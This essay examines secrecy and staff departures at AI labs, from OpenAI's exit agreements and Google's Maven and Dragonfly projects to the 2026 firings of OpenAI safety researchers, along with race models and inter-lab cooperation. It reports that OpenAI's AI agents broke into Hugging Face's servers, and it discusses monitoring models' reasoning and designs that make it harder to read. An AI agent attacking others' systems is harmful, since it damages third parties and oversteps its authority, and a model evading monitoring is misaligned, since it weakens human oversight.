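The terms became public because Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April 2024. He expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth, and he said so online. Vox published the details in May. Altman apologized the next day and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision.

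Vox then published company documents that made this hard to believe. One letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their vested units, according to a passage quoted by the blogger Hasnain. The letter was signed by Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who had told staff that the team noticed the problem only about a month earlier. Gizmodo reported that Altman had signed other documents that gave the company power over former employees' equity, though he may not have read them closely. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

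Shortly before Vox published the documents, Altman told an all-hands meeting that he knew nothing of the clause, according to Futurism. Todor Markov, then a researcher at OpenAI, said in a court declaration that he concluded Altman had lied to employees and was probably lying about other things, including the company's commitment to its charter, which promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, reports that Markov now works at Anthropic.

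Markov's story fits the critics' account better than any other in this dispute. He discovered one concealment, stopped believing earlier assurances, and went to work for a rival. He made the declaration almost a year later, while working for a competitor, so his memory of events may favour his new employer. But he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity, which gave him a financial reason to keep quiet.

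Safety researchers who left before the agreements became public can't have left because of them. The agreements may even have delayed a larger dispute, since people who had resigned over safety couldn't tell former colleagues why. They threatened to punish criticism but didn't prevent anyone from joining a competitor, so the least risky choice for an unhappy researcher was to leave quietly.

### Superalignment and the right to warn

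The exit agreements became public the same week that both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. OpenAI had created the team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike wrote after resigning that the team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike joined Anthropic later that month.

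Fortune reported that OpenAI never gave Leike's team the computing power it had promised. The public didn't know this, but the team did, because managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike's quarrel was therefore over the broken promise and the company's priorities, and an honest explanation of where the chips had gone might have made him angrier.

By August 2024, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence at OpenAI were still there, according to Fortune. Kokotajlo said the departures had "not been like a coordinated thing" and that people were individually giving up. The exits are therefore hard to count as a split, even though many of those who left shared a grievance. Campbell, for example, left when OpenAI dissolved her team later that year. The company had invited the team's members to find other jobs there,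 but she saw none that would let her do the work she cared about.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six withheld their names. The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid staff from criticizing them over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that existing whistleblower protections were not enough because these mostly cover illegal acts, and many AI risks come from legal conduct.

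Kokotajlo's one specific charge in the accompanying newspaper article, Platformer noted, was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this but later confirmed, according to The New York Times, that it had tested the model in India before the joint safety committee approved it. Altman had not told his board about this test. None of the named signatories has founded a frontier lab. They wanted safer ways to complain, which suggests that they still hoped to change the companies they criticized.

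### Hidden projects at Google

Google's staff had a similar fight in 2018, over two projects that most of them hadn't known about. In September 2017 the company had agreed, without announcing it, to help the US Department of Defense with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at Google's cloud business, had warned colleagues in an email to avoid "at ALL COSTS" any mention of AI in publicity about the contract. Employees began discussing the project on internal forums early in 2018, and the press reported it in March.

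About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned, or roughly one in 7,000 Google employees. In June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

The letter objected mainly to the military work, so announcing the contract in advance would probably have started the protest sooner instead of preventing it. But some of those who resigned told Gizmodo that executives had also become less open with staff about controversial decisions and less interested in employees' objections. The secrecy seems to have added to a grievance that employees would have had anyway.

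Secrecy was more central to the dispute over Dragonfly, a search engine that would have hidden results the Chinese government wanted to censor. Only a few hundred people at Google knew about it when The Intercept revealed it in August 2018. About 1,400 employees signed a letter saying they lacked the information to make "ethically-informed decisions about our work". An engineer could have helped the project without knowing what her code was for. Yonatan Zunger, who had worked on Dragonfly's privacy review before leaving Google, later said managers had excluded privacy and security staff from important meetings.

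Jack Poulson, a research scientist at Google, learned of the company's Dragonfly project from the press. He questioned his managers for about a month and then resigned. He said he was one of about five people who had left over the project. Google told Congress in July 2019 that it had ended Dragonfly. Poulson later founded a nonprofit that investigates technology companies' work for governments.

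Both disputes fit Hirschman's prediction that people will stay and protest when a matter affects the public. Thousands signed letters while fewer than 20 reportedly resigned, and the protesters largely got what they wanted, which gave the rest a reason to stay. Starting a competing lab would have been a poor remedy anyway, because it wouldn't have stopped what they objected to at Google.

Google became less open with its staff afterwards. While executives were speaking at a company-wide meeting about Dragonfly, someone passed their remarks to a reporter. In 2019 Sundar Pichai reduced these meetings from weekly to monthly, citing a coordinated effort to share what was said at them.

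### A safety institute that kept its research private

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of AI more capable than people. It has never built frontier models, but its experience shows how secrecy adopted for safety can affect a group. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided that publishing them would help safety. Soares feared that some findings could help others build dangerous AI sooner. He also thought researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to consider whether each idea was safe to publish.

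MIRI was open about its policy of secrecy. But secrecy had already affected colleagues within the institute, according to Jessica Taylor, a researcher there until 2017. In an October 2021 essay on the forum LessWrong, she wrote that many of her colleagues had been working on secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. She wrote that managers told researchers not to ask one another about their work, because an evasive answer might reveal that a secret project existed. She also said someone had discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when powerful AI would arrive, on the grounds that the discussion could speed it up.

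Under such rules, a researcher who doubted that powerful AI was close could not easily tell whether more senior colleagues had seen evidence that she hadn't. Taylor wrote that the atmosphere of fear and secrecy contributed to her mental health crisis in 2017. In a reply, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander put more of the blame on a social circle outside the institute. Both were writing about events from four years earlier. Taylor left before MIRI announced its policy, so her essay is evidence only about how the secrecy began.

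Another critic, who had spent much of a career around people trying to keep secrets, had earlier argued that MIRI's secrecy would hurt its allies more than its adversaries. The critic expected ideas to still spread among safety researchers, but slowly and through rumour, while a large company or government that learned a secret would quickly spread it internally. The critic also expected MIRI to lose donors and collaborators, who would forget about the institute once it stopped talking about its work.

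In December 2020 MIRI reported that its main undisclosed line of research had made too little progress and that it was looking for a new strategy. Outsiders couldn't judge whether secrecy had contributed to the failure, because they hadn't seen the work. No public account describes a group leaving MIRI over its secrecy policy. MIRI's researchers mostly shared the fear behind the policy, which probably made it easier to accept than a rule meant to protect profits.

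## What happens when safety staff share information outside the company?

Safety staff at frontier labs can't keep all their work private by default, the way MIRI's researchers did, because some of them have to answer questions from independent evaluators and discuss shared limits with people at rival labs. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed two employees who did this kind of work, along with a colleague on its safety team.

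The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let two safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

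Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by advocates for whistleblowers, pointed out that the dismissals came two days after Greg Brockman signed a White House accord on 29 September. In the accord, AI companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Altman had also said on 12 September that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea.

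### OpenAI's account

OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October it added that a thorough investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required "a high degree of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

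OpenAI has not said publicly which policies the three violated, what information they mishandled or who received it. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). If so, the company had a legitimate reason to protect it, since such details could help a thief or a competitor. But Bloomberg did not connect the information to any one of the three.

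OpenAI's statements to reporters also leave it unclear how much METR had to do with the decision. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to communication with METR. It told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026), which suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint.

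### Three people, three accounts

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Each also posted a separate account online.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, and that nobody told him what he had said wrong or put anything in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI had never run such an investigation before, and "internal policies were being developed in real time". Korbak had tried to follow the policies as they stood.

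Balesni had been trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models "monitorable". Safety researchers can catch some bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but newer designs may make this reasoning harder to read. According to the letter, he discussed the work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He wrote that in his exit call, OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies, and called the stated reason a pretext.

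Wang's account involves no one outside the company. She was a programme manager on the safety team, and OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email to help with recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked IT to remove it, but IT didn't. The two inboxes appeared as one, so she opened a sensitive message by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access. If that is all that happened, her dismissal shows how strictly OpenAI enforced its internal limits on access to information, but it is little evidence about sharing with evaluators.

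The three also denied being the source for The Information's 1 September article on the technique behind Astra, OpenAI's newest model, and whether it made the model harder to monitor. They said the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said nobody at OpenAI had ever raised it with them.

Both sides could be partly right. OpenAI may have had a clear rule against sharing sensitive information without deciding what counted as sensitive for someone whose job was to brief METR. Korbak could then have followed the rule as he understood it, while his managers, who understood it differently, concluded that he had broken it.

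OpenAI's public silence about the details is weak evidence either way, since employers often avoid discussing dismissals for legal and privacy reasons. Fear of a lawsuit might also explain why the company would refuse to give Korbak the details in private, if it did, but privacy wouldn't. The three have an interest in making their dismissals look unfair. But they sent their letter to people who could check some of it, including a board committee, so inventing Balesni's discussions with board members would have been risky.

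### Are unclear rules worse than strict ones?

Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They argued that if OpenAI could suddenly dismiss people for conduct it had treated as normal a month earlier, everyone who remained had to guess what was allowed.

An unclear rule with a harsh penalty can discourage people from doing things the company wants them to do. Suppose METR asks a researcher a question that she is allowed to answer, but she thinks there is a 5% chance she will be fired for answering. She will probably refer the question to a lawyer or give a vague reply. If a strict rule listed the permitted subjects, she could discuss those freely and would have to avoid only the others. So the uncertainty probably did more harm at OpenAI than a strict written rule would have. The three seem to have thought so too, since they asked the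 company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. They also wanted close, informal contact with those organizations to continue, which a very strict rule would prevent.

The evidence that staff are afraid comes mainly from the three themselves. OpenAI shared with NPR an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," and strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic also described their companies' internal debates to Mills later in the year, though that doesn't prove they were unafraid. Someone worried about dismissal may find it safer to call a reporter anonymously than to have a recorded conversation with METR. If so, harsh enforcement could replace authorized sharing with leaks.

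### What happened to the outside evaluators

Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but it did not. On 16 November the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from the inside.

The plan lets METR look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can examine versions of the model saved during training and decide for itself what to investigate within the agreement's limits. The two sides have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring systems. METR and Redwood had only six days at the company for the Hugging Face inquiry, Nolan noted,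 so the new agreement in some ways gives METR more than it had when Korbak was its contact.

The rules for talking to staff are much tighter than Altman suggested. The team from Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

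Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the deal. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how models behave, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

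OpenAI was already planning controls before the dismissals, so the dismissals may not have caused these limits. On 22 September, it published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before anyone published the findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

The list removes some of the uncertainty that Korbak complained about. Employees on it know they may talk to Apollo, and the others know that OpenAI will hear about any serious conversation. But people are less likely to volunteer a doubt if their employer will learn of it, and Von Arx said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. The rules also cover only the assessors, so they would not have clarified how much Balesni could say to people at other labs.

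### Would the law have protected them?

Greg Casar, a member of Congress, said the dismissals looked like retaliation against whistleblowers and promised to demand transparency from OpenAI. Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, was more cautious because he did not know what the three had shared or with whom. He said California generally protects whistleblowers only when they go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organizations and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

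Casar's description doesn't fit the three researchers' own account very well. Korbak and Balesni say they were doing authorized work, not exposing wrongdoing. A safety researcher in their position could be left unprotected. If her managers later decide that she went too far, she can't rely on her job description to protect her. Nor can she rely on whistleblower law, because METR is not a government agency.

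California's attorney general also subpoenaed OpenAI in the week of the dismissals. His inquiry was about cybersecurity incidents and the risks of OpenAI's models, so the subpoena isn't evidence that officials thought the dismissals were illegal.

### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

Wang wrote that she and her colleagues were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out under suspicious circumstances. In April 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what the two had leaked. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team and had warned the board that OpenAI's security was too weak.

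The fullest account of Aschenbrenner's dismissal is his own, which Mowshowitz summarized in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner said the official reason was that he had shared a document of ideas about safety with outside researchers about six months earlier. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had checked it for sensitive details first and that OpenAI's staff often asked outsiders for comments in this way. He also said the company told him it was dismissing him, rather than just warning him, because of his security memo. OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

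Aschenbrenner's case shows that someone accused of leaking may not object to secrecy in general. He wanted OpenAI to guard its technical secrets more closely, but thought he could safely discuss safety ideas with researchers elsewhere. Korbak and Balesni also distinguished between helping outside safety experts and giving away the company's intellectual property. OpenAI evidently disagreed with Aschenbrenner about what he could share, or at least came to disagree later.

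In both disputes, the dismissed employees said they had followed the norms of the time. This may mean that OpenAI still hadn't made its limits clear after two and a half years. But people who lose their jobs for breaking a rule have a strong incentive to say their colleagues did the same. The best test would be whether other employees shared similar material and kept their jobs, but OpenAI has not released the information needed to check.

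### Which came first, the distrust or the rule?

Aschenbrenner's account suggests that OpenAI used a confidentiality rule against someone its leaders already distrusted. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* cites a report by The Information that the dismissals followed an internal power struggle and that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman five months earlier. If the leak was only the official reason, stricter or clearer rules would not have saved Aschenbrenner's job for long.

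The order of events is harder to establish in the 2026 case. Korbak and Balesni say they heard that OpenAI no longer trusted them because of their contacts with outsiders. Those contacts may have caused the distrust, or, as Balesni believes, they may have been a convenient reason to remove two people who had become a nuisance.

The three don't say they distrusted OpenAI beforehand. They wrote that they could disagree openly until the week of the dismissals, and that they were "immensely proud" to have belonged to the team. They may have praised the old culture partly to win over former colleagues. If they meant it, though, they talked to outsiders while they still trusted the company and lost that trust when it punished them, which is the reverse of the order in the critics' account.

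### Jacob Coxon and his colleagues

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly criticized its safety practices. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns. NPR reported that the attack on Hugging Face contributed to his decision to resign, even though OpenAI's agents carried it out.

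Coxon reportedly complained about how dangerous the technology was and how Anthropic was handling it, not about information his managers had hidden from him. In that respect he resembles the employees who spoke to Mills. His colleagues' support also shows that staff can tell the public something useful without revealing a secret. Outsiders who can't see Anthropic's test results learn a little from knowing that several people who may have seen them are worried.

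A company can tolerate staff sharing opinions about risk more easily than the kind of sharing Korbak's job required, because those opinions don't help a competitor build a model. But evaluators can't do much with opinions alone. METR needed records and technical explanations to investigate the attack, and a lab has commercial reasons to protect both.

### How much power do researchers have?

Coxon's colleagues could speak publicly partly because their employer needs them. Curi reports that the best AI researchers are scarce, and competition for them has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritize safety and accept regulation to keep such people.

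She gives several examples of staff influencing their employers. After some researchers publicly objected to a political group that promotes AI, Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation he had planned to give it. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. OpenAI attributed its positions mainly to what it was seeing in its own technology. Executives were also facing a political backlash, so the researchers were not the only influence.

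This influence helps explain why disputes over safety don't always end in a split. Hirschman argues that managers take complaints more seriously when they know the people complaining could leave. A researcher who can change her employer's policy has less reason to start again elsewhere.

The dismissals show that this power belongs mostly to researchers as a group and to a few individuals whom a rival would pay very large sums to hire. OpenAI could lose three members of its safety staff without much effect on its next model, but it would have struggled to replace the 394 employees who, according to the letter, had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition for slower development. It then defended the dismissals while agreeing with what the three recommended, which shows that a company can give way on policy and still discourage individuals from pressing it too hard.

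### Did they found rivals?

Neither of the people OpenAI dismissed in 2024 founded a competing lab. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund. Izmailov later worked as a researcher at Anthropic, so OpenAI's enforcement of its secrecy rules may have helped a competitor recruit.

It is too early to judge the effect of the 2026 cases, but the letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni does not look like a step toward founding a competitor. People who plan to start a rival usually try to take colleagues with them, as Amodei and Murati did. These three instead urged their former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission, and asked the company to keep working with evaluators. They ended with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which employees had posted online in 2023 when they wanted Altman back.

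## What do secrecy and splitting do to cooperation on safety?

Before OpenAI dismissed him, Mikita Balesni was trying to get rival labs to accept a common limit on how they design their models. A lab will keep to such a limit only if it believes the others are doing the same, and secrecy between labs makes compliance hard to check. Splits create a separate problem because more labs have to agree. Either problem can occur without the other.

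### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how secrecy and splitting affect safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

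A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to a rival team, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If enmity is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and if it is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

How much safety the teams give up depends on what they know. Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − *Δ*. Overtaking is worth about *s* − *Δ* to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. To make overtaking pointless, the leader has to cut its safety to *Δ*/*e*, unless the gap is large enough for it to take full precautions. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of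 disaster to stay ahead.

If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks, but they usually lose to stronger and more careful ones. If teams don't even know their own capability, they all choose *µ*/(*en*), again up to 1. Safety falls as *n* rises because a team in a crowded race is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

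The table applies these formulas to cases in which *µ* is 2. The percentages are the chance of a disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing more about rivals raises the danger here because a strong team drops precautions when it sees another close behind. But no secrecy rule can keep a lab from knowing its own abilities, so only the last two columns are realistic options. Secrecy lowers the risk by 9 percentage points with two bitter rivals and by almost nothing with five. Armstrong and colleagues also found that openness can be safer if teams are fairly friendly and can gain a lot by cutting corners.

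Adding a team usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and gain little by neglecting safety, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win against more competitors.

Enmity between teams can affect risk more than the number of teams does. When two teams know each other's capability and have an enmity of 0.5, adding a third team raises the risk from 23% to 32%, while doubling the enmity raises it to 42%. A bitter split could do both, which would raise the risk to 53%.

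These figures show how the model works and aren't forecasts. The model also treats a new team as an independent arrival, but the founders of a spinoff take people and knowledge from their old lab. If the old lab was in the lead, the split would narrow the gap, and a narrow gap makes a leader careless. But many spinoffs never enter this race. Periodic Labs, for example, works on AI for physical science.

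### When luck matters

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, so even a small lead is extremely valuable. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A number *m*, the race's "decisiveness", sets how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. In a race between two states, each has a 50% chance if *m* is 0, whatever their scores. If *m* is 6, a state whose score is 0.1 higher has about a 65% chance.

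In one model of a race between states, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins. For the values plotted, the two were equally dangerous when decisiveness (*m*) was about 6. When luck matters a lot, close rivals gain little by cutting corners on safety, and a state that knows it is far behind may stop trying to catch up.

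Emery-Xu and colleagues give one historical example in which secrecy sped up an arms race and another in which it helped avoid one. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". American officials couldn't check this and believed they were far behind, so they built missiles quickly. By the time they learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa, by contrast, had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990, and no rival raced to match it. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it. The model also describes two states rather than several companies.

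Two of their other findings are worrying for AI labs. A race probably becomes more decisive as researchers get close to the goal and learn what will work, so information about rivals may be most dangerous late in the race. The race is also more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. Every frontier lab runs its own powerful models, so a lab in second or third place could also cause a disaster.

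### Promises that others can check

Armstrong and colleagues model teams that cannot make deals with each other, but they acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can "interfere with trust building" and make agreements harder to reach. If real labs could agree to slow down, the damage to trust might easily outweigh the few percentage points by which secrecy lowers the risk in the model.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, argues that a company is more likely to develop AI carefully if it trusts others to do the same, gains a lot when everyone is careful, and loses a lot when nobody is. It also helps if the company loses little by being the only careful one and gains little by being the only careless one.

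Inspections can make a lab more willing to be careful. Suppose two labs each value the outcome at 4 if both are careful, 2 if neither is, 3 if only the other lab is careful, and 0 if only they are. A lab should then be careful only if it thinks there is more than a 67% chance that the other will be. Now suppose inspections would reveal cheating early enough for the careful lab to respond, raising the value of being the only careful lab from 0 to 1. The 67% threshold would fall to 50%. A clean inspection would also make a lab more confident that the other is being careful.

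Askell and colleagues thought labs should keep private data and easily misused systems to themselves, and suggested that rivals open up gradually so that no lab risks much at any step. They also noted that some governments had cited the difficulty of monitoring autonomous weapons as a reason not to accept strict rules on them.

Hidden models are a particular problem for an agreement to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. If a disaster is likely enough, even selfish firms may hold back, because it would end both firms' profits. But if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting. A lab that keeps its strongest models in-house therefore makes it harder for its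 rivals to hold back, even if it doesn't intend to cheat.

The number of labs can also affect how hard each one races. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates software engineering for AI research and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In an illustrative case, three competing labs get through this period in 18 months, while a common rule would stretch it to 69 months. In the model, adding labs makes each one race harder because each bears a smaller share of the danger it creates. This result assumes that extra labs don't change the total hazard when all labs spend the same share of their computing power on research. If each new lab brings its own hazard, labs may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

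Gan also found that if every lab published its discoveries immediately, they would all slow to the coordinated pace. This is compatible with the finding that information is dangerous, because the two papers are about different kinds of openness. Learning that a rival is close behind gives a lab a reason to hurry, but if both labs can use each other's methods, hurrying gives neither a lead. Gan notes that real publication is late and incomplete, and that it also helps foreign rivals.

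Secrets can also be useful for bargaining. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the leader in a race shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer. It would fail if the leader had already published everything, because the leader would have nothing left to offer.

Racing can also cause secrecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would probably encourage secrecy and make cooperation on safety research much harder. If so, secrecy and racing could reinforce each other, and a study that found them together wouldn't show which came first.

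### What labs have done together

Labs that hide their methods have still cooperated on safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that attackers could exploit, threats to their systems, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

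Members share this information in confidence. A lab is probably more willing to admit a weakness to five competitors than to the public, so keeping the information from outsiders makes cooperation easier here. But outsiders can't tell how often members warn one another, or whether any lab has disclosed a dangerous capability before releasing a model. The agreement did not cover xAI, which wasn't a member.

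In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Each relaxed some of its safeguards so that the other could see how the underlying models behaved, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more likely than its own to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

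This is the kind of checking Askell and colleagues wanted, because each lab gave a competitor the chance to publish unflattering results. But it covered only models that were already on sale, so it revealed nothing about what either lab was keeping in-house. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to its models, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety testing. The two companies were evidently able to cooperate on safety during a commercial dispute.

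In July 2025, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other organizations published the paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argued that developers should keep models' written reasoning readable, and measure and report how well monitoring works. Balesni and Tomek Korbak led the paper before joining OpenAI.

Enforcing a limit based on the paper would require labs to reveal secrets, though writing it did not. To check that a competitor's new design leaves the reasoning readable, a lab would need to know something about the design, and designs are what labs guard most closely. OpenAI's dismissal of both men in October 2026 could make other researchers more reluctant to discuss such details.

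### The petition

The largest joint statement by AI employees so far is *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition published on 28 July 2026. It warned that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

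The petition had support from leaders of AI companies as well as their staff. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison put the number of signers at 1,324. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic also endorsed the petition as a company, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

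By signing a statement, a lab's employees can signal something about its secrets without revealing them. An OpenAI researcher who can't see Anthropic's unreleased models can still see that hundreds of people who work with them want the option to slow down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that labs may need to coordinate. In Askell and colleagues' terms, the statement should make each lab more confident that others would accept a limit.

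Signatures don't bind a company, though, and they can't show whether it is keeping a promise. The signers said each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios reported that about 40% of the American stock market was tied to AI, and that labs and policymakers feared losing the lead to China. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already ahead.

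Two months later, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House accord, agreeing to safety controls and audits. The accord does not address the speed of AI development and has no penalties for breaking it. Gan argues that the audits could reduce risk but would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain just as much by going faster.

### Do former colleagues cooperate or hold grudges?

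At least seven of the first 20 people listed on the petition had left OpenAI for a competitor, including Amodei, Schulman and Jan Leike. Former colleagues who had stayed signed it too, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Ilya Sutskever, who had tried to remove Altman, also signed.

Former colleagues probably find some kinds of cooperation easier because they know whom to call, use the same technical language and have some idea whom they can trust. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models despite the angry split that led to Anthropic's founding, so a grudge between leaders doesn't always prevent cooperation. But it's hard to say how much the old friendships helped. Employees of Google and Meta also signed the petition, and many of them had never worked at OpenAI.

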